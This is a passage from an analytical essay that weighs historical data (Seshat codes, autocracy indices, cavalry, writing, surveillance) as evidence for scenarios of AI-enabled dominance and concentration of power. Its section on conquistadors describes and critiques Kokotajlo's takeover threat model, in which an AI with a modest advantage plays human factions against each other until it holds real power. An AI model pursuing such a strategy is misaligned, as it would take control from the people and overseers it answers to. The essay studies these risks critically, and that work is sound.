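The concentration of power could also depend on complexity without rising steadily with it. *Was There Ever an Axial Age?*, a chapter by Whitehouse, François and other members of the Seshat team, argues that despotism was worst in mid-sized societies. It reports human sacrifice in fewer than 10 percent of small-scale societies and more than 80 percent of mid-scale ones, but rarely in the largest. Its explanation is that fear can control a small or medium-sized state with a united elite, while a larger state has more factions that can organize coups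 and revolts. On this account, very large states had to treat their people better or collapse.

Human sacrifice is a better measure of brutality than of who makes decisions, and an emperor can hold absolute power without it. But if autocracy also peaked at intermediate levels of social complexity, the straight line that Feinman and colleagues fitted between autocracy and population would largely miss the peak, so their weak correlation does not rule one out.

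### Seshat's codes for constraints on rulers

Two of the 12 traits in the study by Mullins and colleagues concern power directly. "Constraint on executive" covers whether anyone could limit the ruler, for example by vetoing a decision or refusing to provide money or troops. "Impeachment" is about whether people could punish or remove a ruler for abusing power. The researchers traced all 12 traits at century intervals over five millennia in ten regions, five of which usually count as homes of the Axial Age.

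The case summaries show that sophisticated government and constraints on rulers often did not occur together. The entry for Hawaii comes from Whitehouse and colleagues, who later extended the comparison to 13 regions.

| Place and period | Formal law | Full-time bureaucrats | Constraints on the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, third millennium BCE | Yes | Yes | Scholars disagree |
| China, from the Shang dynasty through most of the imperial period | Yes | Yes, or an early form | None that were serious |
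| Persia under the Achaemenids | Yes | Yes | None that were significant |
| Roman Republic | Yes | No | Clear |
| Rome under the emperors | Yes | Only at the very end | Weaker |
| Hawaii before European contact | No | No | No formal ones |

Whether a state had a bureaucracy is a poor guide to whether anyone could overrule its leader. China's rulers governed through professional officials and faced no serious constraints. The Roman Republic did constrain its leaders, although it had no professional officials. A simple government could also lack formal checks on its rulers, as Hawaii's did.

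Whitehouse and colleagues found that the 12 traits generally became more common over time, but with many reversals. In Italy, autocracy grew as Christianity spread. The Incas built a very large and complex empire without most of the traits, which doesn't fit the idea that great size forces rulers to accept limits.

These codes are closer to the concentration hypothesis than Scale, Hier or Gov, but they are crude. A constraint counts even if people seldom used it or it was only an unwritten norm. Mullins and colleagues say that law and precedent still limited Roman emperors to some degree, so a simple "present" could hide much of the difference between an emperor and an elected consul. The code for impeachment doesn't distinguish removal by a court from removal by army officers. If generals can depose an emperor, he is not all-powerful, but very few people may still hold power.

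Experts can also judge the same country differently. Mullins and colleagues, who looked for ways to block or remove an emperor, see no serious constraints on China's rulers for most of the imperial period. Blanton and Fargher, who studied how states were financed, gave Ming China 14.5 out of 18 for control over the ruler, using a graded scale that included limits on his use of resources. A study of weapons and power could reach different conclusions depending on which score it used.

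### What house sizes add

Inequality in house sizes offers a check that doesn't depend on written laws. Archaeologists usually measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all houses are the same size and approaches 1 as one house takes up nearly all the space. For *n* houses with sizes *x* and an average size of *m*,

Gini = (sum of |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| over all ordered pairs) / (2*n*²*m*)

Four houses of 50, 50, 100 and 200 square metres have a Gini of 0.31. Replacing the largest with a palace of 1,000 square metres raises it to 0.60.

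Feinman and colleagues had Gini values for house size for 20 of their 40 observations. They split the autocracy index into its two parts, the concentration of power and the exclusion of citizens, which are only moderately related (R² = 0.514). House-size inequality had an R² of 0.518 with concentration but only 0.049 with exclusion. With 20 cases, however, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.78 for concentration and from 0 to 0.37 for exclusion. The intervals overlap, so the difference between the two results may be partly due to chance.

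Some of the correlation may also arise because palaces can count in both measures. The concentration score includes the palace's size relative to an average house, and the palace also raises the Gini if it is in the sample of houses. House size measures wealth better than authority. Twenty rich families who share power can produce the same Gini as one royal family surrounded by wealthy courtiers. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020) notes that large groups, political hierarchy and high wealth inequality often coincide, "though not completely".

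Palaces leave more lasting evidence than assemblies, which also weakens all of these measures. Feinman and colleagues say that their evidence comes more from high-status settings than from ordinary people, which makes political power easier to study than popular participation. Seshat's codes for constraints have a similar weakness, because a veto or a procedure for removing a ruler is hard to detect without texts. If councils become visible only when people start writing about them, rulers will seem to have accepted more limits over time even if only the records changed.

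## Whether the data can isolate the effect of a sudden lead

Even with exact records of how concentrated power was in every past state, historians could test the AI scenarios only if they also knew which of several rivals had the better weapons and how quickly it got them. Those scenarios begin with a capability lead, but Seshat's MilTech score covers the military technology a polity used, regardless of what its rivals had.

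### The same score for a leader and an equal

Seshat can give the same MilTech score to two kingdoms with very different leads over their neighbours. For example, two kingdoms might each score 30, on a scale that reaches about 40. The northern kingdom's three neighbours also score 30, while the southern kingdom's three neighbours score 10, because they have spears and bows but no horses, iron or stone walls. If the lead is a kingdom's score minus that of its best-armed neighbour, it is 0 in the north and 20 in the south. The northern kingdom could lose any war it starts, while the southern one can demand tribute from all three neighbours.

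Turchin and colleagues use a high score as a proxy for intense warfare around a polity. The proxy fits the northern kingdom but fits the southern kingdom badly, because nobody nearby could threaten the southern kingdom. The proxy therefore works best where rivals are roughly equal.

Successful weapons often spread to rivals. In their 2021 study of military technology, Turchin and colleagues describe how a new weapon pushed everyone within its reach to copy it and improve their defences. More powerful bows and crossbows, for example, led to mail, scale and plate armour. This fits Turchin's theory, which depends on war becoming more dangerous for everyone, but it means the data mostly describe what happened after the first user's lead had gone.

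IronCav, the strongest predictor in the 2022 study of 17 theories, is even further from measuring a lead. It marks when iron and cavalry reached a region, so the first and last rulers there to adopt cavalry get the same value.

The study follows only 35 small areas scattered across the world, so it omits most of the neighbours whose scores an analyst would need to subtract to calculate leads.

### What happens between two century marks

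Seshat's series also record each area only once a century. Suppose a general with the only cannons in the country overthrows a ruling council in 1220, and its supporters defeat his son and restore it in 1250. The entries for 1200 and 1300 would both describe government by a council. If such episodes start at random dates, one that lasts 30 years has only a 30 percent chance of including a century mark, while one that lasts 200 years is certain to include one. A list of rulers drawn from the century marks would therefore contain too few short-lived seizures of power and make concentrated power look more durable than it was.

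Quick and lasting successes cause a different problem. Take an invented archipelago where guns arrive in 1780 and one chief has conquered all the islands by 1800:

| Date | Guns | Population of the polity | Growth over the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | Absent | 30,000 | Tenfold |
| 1800 | Present | 300,000 | None |
| 1900 | Present | 300,000 | |

A lagged regression uses a polity's weapons at one date to predict its size a century later. Guns built a large state in this archipelago in twenty years, but in the data all of that growth follows a date without guns, and none comes later. Taken alone, the archipelago would therefore count against the idea that guns build large states. An analyst could instead compare guns and size at the same date, but would then lose the evidence about which came first.

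The Spanish conquest of Mexico fits this pattern. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, and his forces took the Aztec capital in 1521. Seshat's series for the Basin of Mexico would show an Aztec polity without iron or cavalry in 1500 and a much larger Spanish empire with both in 1600. In the regression, this increase in polity size follows the 1500 century mark, when IronCav was 0.

The method works much better for slow effects, such as the rise of the largest empires three or four centuries after cavalry appeared. A capability jump is fast by definition, and many of its effects could start and finish between two consecutive database entries.

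### Common causes and noisy records

Even when events unfold slowly enough, a lag cannot rule out a common cause that affects the predictor first. Suppose a new trade route brings iron to a valley within a century, and tolls on the route pay for a larger state in the next century. Iron would predict the larger state even if nobody used iron in war.

Errors in the data can also produce an effect where none exists. The regression is supposed to compare polities that started at the same size, but it has only their recorded size. When that record is noisy, a polity's weapons provide a second clue to how large it really was, and the regression mistakes the clue for a cause. In the simplest case, weapons have no effect and every polity keeps its size. The false coefficient for weapons is then

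*ρ*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *rρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between weapons and true size, and *r* is the share of the variation in recorded size that is real. The 2022 study gives an R² of 0.55 between MilTech and Scale in the same century, which makes *ρ* about 0.74. If a tenth of the variation in recorded Scale were random error, the false coefficient would be about 0.15. A polity one standard deviation better armed than another would seem to end up 0.15 standard deviations larger a century later because of its weapons.

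MilTech had no significant effect on Scale, so errors like these did not produce a false result for MilTech. But IronCav was in the same model and also helps indicate a polity's true size, so it could have absorbed some of the false effect. The problem is smaller if a coder's error stays the same from century to century, because it then affects both the starting point and the outcome.

Societies that are close together or related may also grow at the same time. The researchers control for this with two extra terms. To predict a polity's size, they add up the sizes of the other polities in the sample a century earlier and give nearby ones more weight:

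weight = exp(−distance / *d*)

The data determine *d*, which sets how fast the influence fades. If *d* were 1,000 km, a polity 500 km away would have a weight of 0.61 and one 3,000 km away a weight of 0.05. The second term bases its weights on language. Two places that share a language get a weight of 1, two in the same branch of a language family get 0.5, and two that share only the wider family get 0.25.

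These terms can detect whether large states encourage large states nearby, or whether related peoples organize in similar ways. They are less good at controlling for several changes that arrive together. If horses, coins and new crops reach a region at the same time, the size of its neighbours a century earlier will account for only part of the effect of the coins and crops.

### One invention and many adopters

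This matters especially for cavalry. According to Turchin and colleagues, mounted warfare arose only once, among stateless people on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas, and spread from there to the rest of the world.

They treat the single origin as a strength. Large states cannot have caused an invention that came from people without states, so the influence must run from cavalry to states. This is convincing for the invention itself but less so for adoption, since the researchers also note that agrarian empires such as China went to great lengths to obtain enough horses. A state that was already large and rich could do this more easily than a small one.

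A single origin also makes the results from different regions less independent. If two peoples who had never met had each invented cavalry, and large empires had followed both times, that would be two tests of the theory. When one invention spreads through twenty regions, the twenty results may be closer to one test, because anything else that spread along the same routes would appear to have the same effect. Contacts across Central Asia had already carried wheat, cattle, bronze working and chariots between the two ends of Eurasia in the third and second millennia BCE.

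Turchin and colleagues reply that cavalry reached different parts of the world at very different times, which amounts to a natural experiment. In any century, they can compare places that had cavalry with places that did not, especially the Americas.

The reply weakens some rival explanations. A worldwide trend, such as population growth, would have affected regions with and without horses alike, so it cannot easily explain why large states appeared in one region a thousand years before another. However, the comparison is fair only if the date horses arrived is unrelated to a region's other reasons for growing. Horses tended to come earlier to places near the steppe and the routes across it, and those places differed from remote ones in trade, crops and exposure to other empires. In the Americas, horses arrived on Spanish ships together with steel, guns and officials of a European state.

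The checks in the 2022 study do little to account for spread from one area to another. Resampling whole histories at random still treats the 35 areas as independent, and leaving out one world region at a time keeps most of the data from the same spreading event.

### How easily maps produce false results

Economists have measured how misleading such patterns can be. Many persistence studies claim that a place's distant past explains its present, for instance that the slave trade still holds back African economies. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly (2019) ran regressions on pure noise to test his suspicion that these studies' impressive statistics arose because neighbouring places resemble each other.

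In a new version of the work, under the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two random values, called "Historical Variable" and "Modern Outcome". The two variables were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values of each. A regression then estimated the effect of the first on the second. Researchers usually judge such a result by its *t*-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and call it significant if the *t*-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2. That should happen by chance in 5 percent of trials. Without a correction for location, it happened in 38 percent, and in 8 percent the *t*-statistic was above 4 or below −4, which should be extremely rare.

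This is because the data from each town mostly duplicate the data from its neighbours. The variance of the average over the towns was about 20 times what it would have been if the towns had been independent, so for estimating an average, the 250 towns gave about as much information as 12 independent ones.

Conley and Kelly then reanalysed one leading regression from each of 30 persistence studies in top journals. They allowed for broad geographic trends and grouped the places into a few large clusters, usually four. Most of the original results had a *p*-value of about 0.001 or less, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong at most about once in a thousand trials. After the corrections, only two of the 30 were significant at the 5 percent level. One of the results that lost significance was about whether technology as far back as 1000 BCE shaped the wealth of modern nations,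 and its *p*-value rose to 0.23.

They say this does not disprove the 30 studies. The effects may be real, but the data are too repetitive to measure them. The test is also demanding, since with four clusters a *t*-statistic has to reach 3.2 to count as significant.

Shared ancestry can mislead in the same way. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) show this in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, using simulated data on 236 nations. When neighbouring nations were strongly similar, ordinary regressions produced false relationships in up to 77 percent of trials. When nations with related languages were strongly similar, the rate was 36 percent, and the common remedy of grouping nations by language family lowered it only to 32 percent. Modelling how closely each pair of languages is related removed the excess false positives.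 The researchers also reanalysed 12 published correlations, and six became compatible with no relationship.

These error rates do not carry over directly to Seshat. Both teams simulated places at a single moment, while the Seshat model predicts each area partly from its own past, which removes many of the fixed differences between regions. The model's language term also uses degrees of relatedness, which is closer to the remedy that worked than to the one that failed. Still, the *p*-value for IronCav, below 0.000001 for all three outcomes, is less reassuring than it looks, because the persistence studies had very small *p*-values too.

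Conley and Kelly use a placebo test that would suit the cavalry question well. An analyst would invent hundreds of imaginary innovations that had no effect on anything, each starting at a random place and spreading about as fast as cavalry did. The analyst would put each one into the model in place of IronCav and count how often it seemed to matter as much as IronCav did. The single origin of cavalry would be a minor worry if this happened in one trial out of a thousand, but the study's main result would be weak if it happened in one out of five.

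Controls can also be too strict. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) argues that controlling for location or ancestry by default can introduce bias as well as remove it, and that researchers should first decide what they think caused what. For example, if cavalry did lead to empires, and horses reached each region according to its distance from the steppe, then a model that controls for that distance will remove much of the real effect. Statistics alone cannot determine how much of the pattern is due to horses and how much is due to other effects of being near the steppe.

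### Hawaii and the Comanche

Individual cases can show details that the database leaves out, such as who got a weapon first, whom they fought, and how long it took. Hawaii is the closest match to the AI scenarios among the cases that Turchin and colleagues discuss. When James Cook's expedition arrived in 1778, at least four chiefdoms ruled the islands. The largest island had switched back and forth between one ruler and several. Soon after Western weapons reached Hawaii, Kamehameha I, who ruled one of the chiefdoms, united all the islands with their help.

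This is good evidence for the dominance hypothesis on a timescale of years and decades. It is less clear how much of his success was due to a lead, because the short account includes no comparison of his weapons with those of the rival chiefs. The case also provides little evidence about the concentration of power inside a polity. Decisions for the archipelago passed from several courts to one, but members of the Seshat team found no formal constraints on Hawaiian rulers even before Europeans came. The guns gave one such ruler more territory without removing any council or court that had held him back.

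Horses had a slower effect on the Great Plains of North America. The Spaniards brought them in the 16th century, and the horses spread north from Mexico. By the 18th century the Comanche, a confederation of nomads, controlled the entire southern Plains and raided deep into Mexico and Texas. The United States overran them in the 19th century.

The Comanche case also supports the dominance hypothesis, but other Plains peoples rode horses too, so skill and organization must have contributed to Comanche dominance. Turchin and colleagues compare the Comanche to the confederations of the Eurasian steppe. A confederation can dominate its neighbours without giving one man control over its members, and Comanche bands kept their own leaders. In this respect they resembled the invented valley where every household owned a horse. The 35 areas of the Seshat sample do not include the southern Plains, so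 the statistics do not cover this case.

### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

The best-known argument that uses a historical sudden lead to draw conclusions about AI concerns three European commanders of the early 16th century. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) argues against the idea that an AI would need godlike technology, or more resources than everyone else combined, to take over the world.

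Cortés landed with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and faced an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Europeans with him, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, some from enemies with more cannons than him.

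Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors had only moderately better technology. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic skill that the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI with a moderate advantage might do the same by advising one human faction against the others, until the AI held the real power.

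Matthew Barnett, one of Kokotajlo's readers, objected that European diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir. Two surviving sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had reduced an empire's strength by 90 percent, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. Barnett answered that a state that loses most of its people, including its commanders, does not keep functioning at a tenth of its former strength. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

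The order of events in Mexico partly supports Barnett. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage before the epidemic, which shows what surprise and audacity could achieve without disease. But the Aztecs then drove him out of the city, and he lost many of his men. He won only after smallpox had spread through the country and he had gathered a far larger army.

The other difficulty is that most of Cortés's army was local. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors for the final assault in 1521, so at most about one soldier in 80 was Spanish. The people of Tlaxcala, his main allies, had been thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs and had their own reasons to fight. Commenters on the talk add that the Spaniards at first left most local power structures in place and collected tribute through the existing elites. Kokotajlo accepts that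 allies mattered and counts winning them as part of the skill. But a lead that works only where millions of people already resent their rulers is a more limited advantage than one that lets 500 men conquer an empire on their own.

In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that the new tactics and forms of organization that changed war within Europe were absent from European expeditions overseas. He attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to deference to powerful non-Western states. If he is right, the early colonial empires are poor evidence for Turchin's claim that gunpowder created them. Three cases cannot prove much, but Afonso, the only one of the three without an epidemic to help him, had the most limited result. He took ports and left the large Asian empires standing.

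Kokotajlo expected the charge that he had picked only successes. He answers that three such conquests, by people from the same small part of the world within a few decades, can hardly be a coincidence. He had never heard of Afonso before he wrote the essay, and found him by looking for a third example that he predicted would exist. This is better than choosing familiar stories, but a search for similar conquests will find them no matter how many expeditions failed. When someone at the talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. He added that there had probably been failed attempts to conquer India. Whether the success rate was high depends on whether to count parties that never reached an empire. To estimate it properly, someone would have to list every small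 force with somewhat better weapons that attacked a much larger state, including forgotten ones.

Mexico and Peru are among the strongest examples of dominance, however much weapons contributed, but they are weaker examples of a small group taking power and keeping it for itself. Cortés had no authority for his expedition and had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves. Afonso's rivals at home had him demoted. After the fighting, the territory belonged to a distant crown that had contributed little to the conquest.

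Inside the conquered empires, a few foreigners did gain great power over millions of people, at least for a time. But they were helped by the fact that power there was already concentrated. Both Cortés and Pizarro seized an emperor and gave orders through him. This tactic would have achieved much less against the Comanche, who had no single ruler to capture.

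## What writing, records and surveillance did to power

Weapons let a ruler defeat rivals, but to control his own subjects he also has to know who they are, what they own and what they are planning. Many AI scenarios depend on this kind of knowledge at least as much as on weapons. A government using AI to repress its opponents, as Amodei fears, would first have to find them.

In the past, better information could concentrate power or spread it. A ruler with a register of fields and households knows whom he can tax and how heavily, so he needs less help from people who know the land. But subjects can read what the ruler is allowed to do in a law carved on a public wall, and see where their taxes went in published accounts. The same script can serve both purposes, so its effect on power should depend on who can read and what they write down.

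Better records complicate the theory that rulers who need taxes have to share power. In that theory, taxpayers have leverage partly because they can hide their grain. A king who knows what every field yields can tax heavily and bargain less, so better information could concentrate power even if the source of his revenue didn't change.

### Thirteen items and no census

Information was one of the 17 possible causes in the 2022 study by Turchin and colleagues. Some theories hold that governments became more specialized because they had to manage growing flows of information, and that a bureaucracy needs writing and a literate class from which to recruit. The study's variable for these theories, called Info, combines 13 items that coders mark present or absent:

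- four on ways of recording: mnemonic devices, non-written records, a script, and written records
- nine kinds of text: lists, calendars, sacred texts, religious literature, practical literature, history, philosophy, scientific literature and fiction

Info appeared in two of the three best models, where its effect was positive but not statistically significant, and was absent from the third. On this evidence, it was at most a weak driver of larger and more specialized states.

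The result is weak evidence about surveillance, because Info is a poor measure of a ruler's ability to monitor people. Suppose one kingdom's scribes keep an up-to-date list of every household and its harvest, and write nothing else. That kingdom scores 3, for its script, written records and lists. A neighbouring kingdom has no such list, so its king knows far less about his subjects. But it scores 9, for its script, written records, scripture, commentaries, calendars, history, philosophy, science and novels.

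The items also don't record how much a text covers or who could read it. Either an inventory of the palace sheep or a census of the whole country is enough to mark "lists" as present.

Feinman and colleagues come closer in their 2026 study of autocracy. Three of their proxies concern whether ordinary people could get information about what the government was doing. The first is whether writing had a restricted audience. The second is the theme of the writing, coded 1 for dynastic or transactional and 0 for calendric or economic. The third concerns decision-making spaces.

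These codes cannot explain the autocracy index because they are part of it. When experts have evidence for all three proxies, each contributes a third of a point. Two otherwise identical cities would differ by 0.67 on the index's scale of 6 if one had restricted, dynastic writing and the other had widely read calendars. A fair test would recalculate the index without both proxies and check whether places with restricted writing still scored as more autocratic. Even then, the theme of a text would be an uncertain guide to politics, because economic writing lowers the autocracy score and a secret tax register counts as economic writing.

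### Size first, then writing

Info might also look weak because records matter only at a certain stage of growth. Shin and colleagues proposed something like this in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, a reanalysis of 414 Seshat data points from 285 polities in 30 regions. In that version of the data, one dimension captured 77 percent of the variation in nine measures of complexity, and the researchers examined the second, which captured another 6 percent.

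This second dimension measures information relative to size. Writing, money and texts raise a society's score (with weights of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.24), while territory, the population of the capital and total population lower it (−0.35, −0.27 and −0.25). When the researchers ordered the societies from least to most complex, the moving average of the score fell, then rose, then fell again.

They interpret the two turning points as thresholds. Small societies mostly grow in size until they reach a Scale Threshold, where poor record-keeping begins to hold them back. These societies then develop writing, money and more kinds of text. After an Information Threshold, these tools let them grow in size again. Upper Egypt was near the Scale Threshold around 3600 BCE. The Kansai region of Japan was close to the Information Threshold around 400 CE and had passed it by 500. By about 600, the region had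 a national treasury and had begun to adopt Chinese script and fiscal policies.

If this is right, it need not contradict the 2022 result, because a regression that gives Info one coefficient for societies of every size would average a strong effect in mid-sized societies with weak effects in the smallest and largest ones.

But some of the pattern follows from the method, which makes the second dimension uncorrelated with the first. If the average falls over one stretch, it has to rise over another. The final fall could also occur because a society's score for texts cannot rise once it has every kind of text that Seshat counts, while its population can keep growing. Shin and colleagues mention such saturation as a possible reason why the most complex societies look so alike. They also found the thresholds mainly by inspecting plots.

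The Americas fit the pattern least well. Only the Inca polity at Cuzco passed the Information Threshold there, and its information score was unusually low for its size. The Incas kept records on knotted strings called *quipu*. The sample did not include the Maya, Teotihuacan or the Aztecs, which would have made a better test.

Even a firm result would concern the size of states rather than who ruled them.

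### Taxes before writing

Writing may have come after rulers already had power, unlike cavalry, which began with people without states. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, Stasavage (2020) reports that 85 percent of the texts from the Sumerian city of Ur record an economic transaction. He also finds that 49 percent of the societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample that mainly grew cereals had writing or something equivalent, compared with 13 percent of those that mainly grew tubers. Tubers usually don't store well, so there is less to keep accounts of.

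Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, tried to work out the order in which cultures acquired traits such as grain growing and taxation. They placed data on 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages. Biologists use similar logic to reconstruct the history of a trait in related species. If two closely related cultures both tax their members, their common ancestor may have done so too. A computer tries many possible histories of gains and losses along the branches and estimates how often each change happens. If branches with grain later acquire taxation more often than branches without it, grain predicts taxation.

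Opie and Atkinson found that growing grain most likely came before states, and that it predicted the later emergence of taxation. Writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes, which fits the idea that people adopted it to record taxes. In *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, written for general readers, they explain that grain is easy to tax because it grows above ground, ripens at a predictable time and keeps well. They draw on the anthropologist James Scott, who compared the earliest states to protection rackets that forced people to grow grain and then took a share.

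The method accounts for shared ancestry from the start, which many cross-cultural studies fail to do. It is less suited to traits that spread between unrelated peoples, because a tree of languages can easily misdate something that passed from one branch to another. Writing is one of the clearest examples of such a trait. According to Stasavage, most societies with writing borrowed it from their neighbours, and scholars think people invented it independently in only about three places. Opie and Atkinson say that the assumptions of their model limit any causal interpretation, and that small samples make several results less reliable.

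If taxation did come first, writing did not create the first powerful rulers, but it could still have made existing rulers stronger. Testing this requires comparing places that were similar before some of them began to write. *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) studies 32 Mesopotamian polities between 3500 and 2900 BCE, when the region's first cities were growing and writing first appeared there. Comparing neighbours over six centuries is much closer to a fair test than comparing Mesopotamia with Iceland. However, the paper measures state capacity, meaning what a government is able to do, which does not show how concentrated power is, because a capable government can answer to one person or to many.

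### Councils that knew the land

The best evidence on information and shared power comes from *Origins of Early Democracy*, in which Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) measure how hard it was for rulers to know what their subjects produced. They argue that rulers were more likely to govern with a council when they could not easily observe production themselves.

An invented kingdom shows why. Half of its households farm good land and harvest 15 sacks of grain each, and the other half harvest 12. Every household needs 8 sacks to live and will leave if the tax takes it below that. The king cannot tell good land from poor, so the most he can take without driving anyone away is 4 sacks from each household. If he demanded 7, the poorer half would leave, and he would collect an average of 3.5 sacks per original household. If he knew which land was which, he could take 7 sacks from each good farm and 4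 from each poor one, an average of 5.5.

Knowing the land is therefore worth 1.5 sacks per household to him. Local councillors know the land, and he may offer them a say in government to get that knowledge. If the good land yielded only 13 sacks, the knowledge would be worth half a sack per household. So councils should be more common where the land varies more from place to place.

To test this, the researchers used estimates of how many calories crops could yield in nine map squares around each society. Each square is about 9 km across at the equator. They measured how much the land varies by taking the standard deviation of the nine values, then compared it with whether the society had a local or central council in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. About 60 percent of the 158 societies in their main comparison had a council.

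*Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* reports a coefficient of 0.064 for variability, with a standard error of 0.022. The paper uses a transformation of variability that is close to a logarithm for large values, so doubling variability is associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the probability of a council (0.064 × 0.69). The effect is modest, but councils cannot have changed how fertile the surrounding land was, which rules out reverse causation.

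Variable land might also be rugged land, where villages are hard to conquer and easy to leave. The coefficient was still about 0.05 and significant after the researchers controlled for ruggedness, rivers, rainfall and habitat diversity. When they compared only societies with the same main crop, the coefficient fell to 0.052 and its standard error rose to 0.032, so the result could be due to chance. This comparison also had 30 fewer societies, however. Correcting for similarities between neighbouring societies hardly changed the standard errors, but the stricter method that Conley and Kelly applied to persistence studies might change them.

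The relationship was strong in the eastern Americas but absent in Africa. Ahmed and Stasavage expected some regional differences, because in their theory variable land should matter only where people can realistically revolt or leave.

Councils were more common where the crops that crossed the Atlantic after 1492 increased local variability more. The researchers used these crops to address the objection that a ruler could presumably learn the land over a few generations and then dismiss the council. The new crops changed how much each place could produce, which made old knowledge less useful.

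### The bureaucratic alternative

A ruler who doesn't want to share power can instead send officials to measure the fields. About a third of the societies in the sample had bureaucrats, whom Stasavage defines as subordinates the ruler chose from outside the ruler's family. Among societies without bureaucrats, those with councils had clearly more variable land than those without, but among societies with bureaucrats, the land was about equally variable whether or not there was a council.

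We would expect this if bureaucrats could replace councils as a source of information. But a third of the sample is at most about 60 societies, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The sample also covers each society at only one point in time, so we can't tell whether any ruler hired officials and then stopped consulting the council. Stasavage thinks the order matters, because people who are already used to meeting in an assembly may keep control of a bureaucracy that comes later.

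He argues that several technologies helped bureaucrats do without local advice. By the end of the 14th century, officials of China's Ming dynasty were drawing "fish scale" maps, named after the shapes of the plots, which recorded soil quality field by field. The government used them to set different tax rates. Aztec land registers had symbols for soil types. England's Domesday Book, a survey of taxable wealth from the 1080s, records little or nothing about soil. In his view, medieval European rulers had to call assemblies partly because they lacked such tools.

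Writing made all of these tools more useful, especially where only a small administrative elite had mastered it. This is the clearest historical argument that better information concentrated power, but the capabilities it concerns developed over centuries.

The conclusion about China depends on whose measure of power we use, because Blanton and Fargher rated Ming rulers as far more constrained than Mullins and colleagues did. Europe also differed from China in many other ways, including the size of its states, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much the maps mattered.

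### Britain's cables

All these cases concern what a government knew about its own subjects, but information can also give one state a lead over others. In a blog post, Reddy describes how Britain came to dominate the world's submarine telegraph cables from the late 19th century. Britain's "All-Red Line" connected the empire through cables that came ashore on British territory where possible. Rivals could not easily copy the network because they would have needed landing sites around the world, factories to make cables, and ships to lay and repair them.

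When war began in August 1914, Britain cut Germany's undersea cables. German long-distance messages then had to travel by routes that Britain could monitor, censor or block. Britain's advantage came from controlling the cables. Info would not capture it, because both countries had every kind of text that Info lists.

Britain's advantage from the cables lasted for decades but weakened as other countries built their own routes and radio provided an alternative. Reddy adds that other states recognized the risk of depending on a foreign hub. The short account doesn't separate the effect of the cables from that of the British navy, which protected them and could reach Germany's cables.

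The case of Britain's telegraph cables supports a limited form of the dominance hypothesis, because the cables gave Britain leverage over other states, although it did not use them to conquer those states. The case does not support the concentration hypothesis, because Parliament extended the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, while Britain still had its cable network.

### Facial recognition in China

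With modern records, researchers can track month by month who bought a surveillance technology. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, combines Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with data on local unrest. After unrest, local authorities bought more of the technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because protests often die down without any cameras. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how easily people can gather in the streets and which the police cannot control. The same weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

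They also found that the companies that won these contracts went on to develop more new software, including for commercial customers. The government's demand for control therefore helped improve the technology it used for control. Seshat could not detect a feedback loop like this because it happened within about a decade.

This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the ancient cases, but it covers one country where a single party already held power. Facial recognition helped the authorities prevent protests. The study doesn't test whether the same cameras would weaken elections or courts in a country with independent ones, or whether they moved power from many officials to a few within the Chinese state.

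## How long concentrated power has lasted

A seizure of power matters much more if nobody can reverse it. The persistence hypothesis is that concentrated power stays concentrated, but what persists could be a ruler, a dynasty, a state or a form of government. In imperial China, these four lasted for very different lengths of time.

*Here today, gone tomorrow?*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE had a half-life of ten years, meaning that half ended within ten years, half of the rest within another ten, and so on. At that rate, only about 3 percent should have reached 50 years. Dynasties lasted longer, but the ecologist Chi Xu puts their upper limit at around 300 years in the Santa Fe Institute's press release *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023). Rule by emperors continued, with interruptions,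 for more than two thousand years.

Concentrated power therefore survived in China even though no person or family kept it for very long, which falls well short of lock-in.

### From a yearly risk to a lifespan

Researchers who study lifespans work with the hazard rate, the probability that something that has lasted until now will end in the next year. If the hazard rate *h* is the same every year, the probability of lasting *t* years is

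*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*)^*t*

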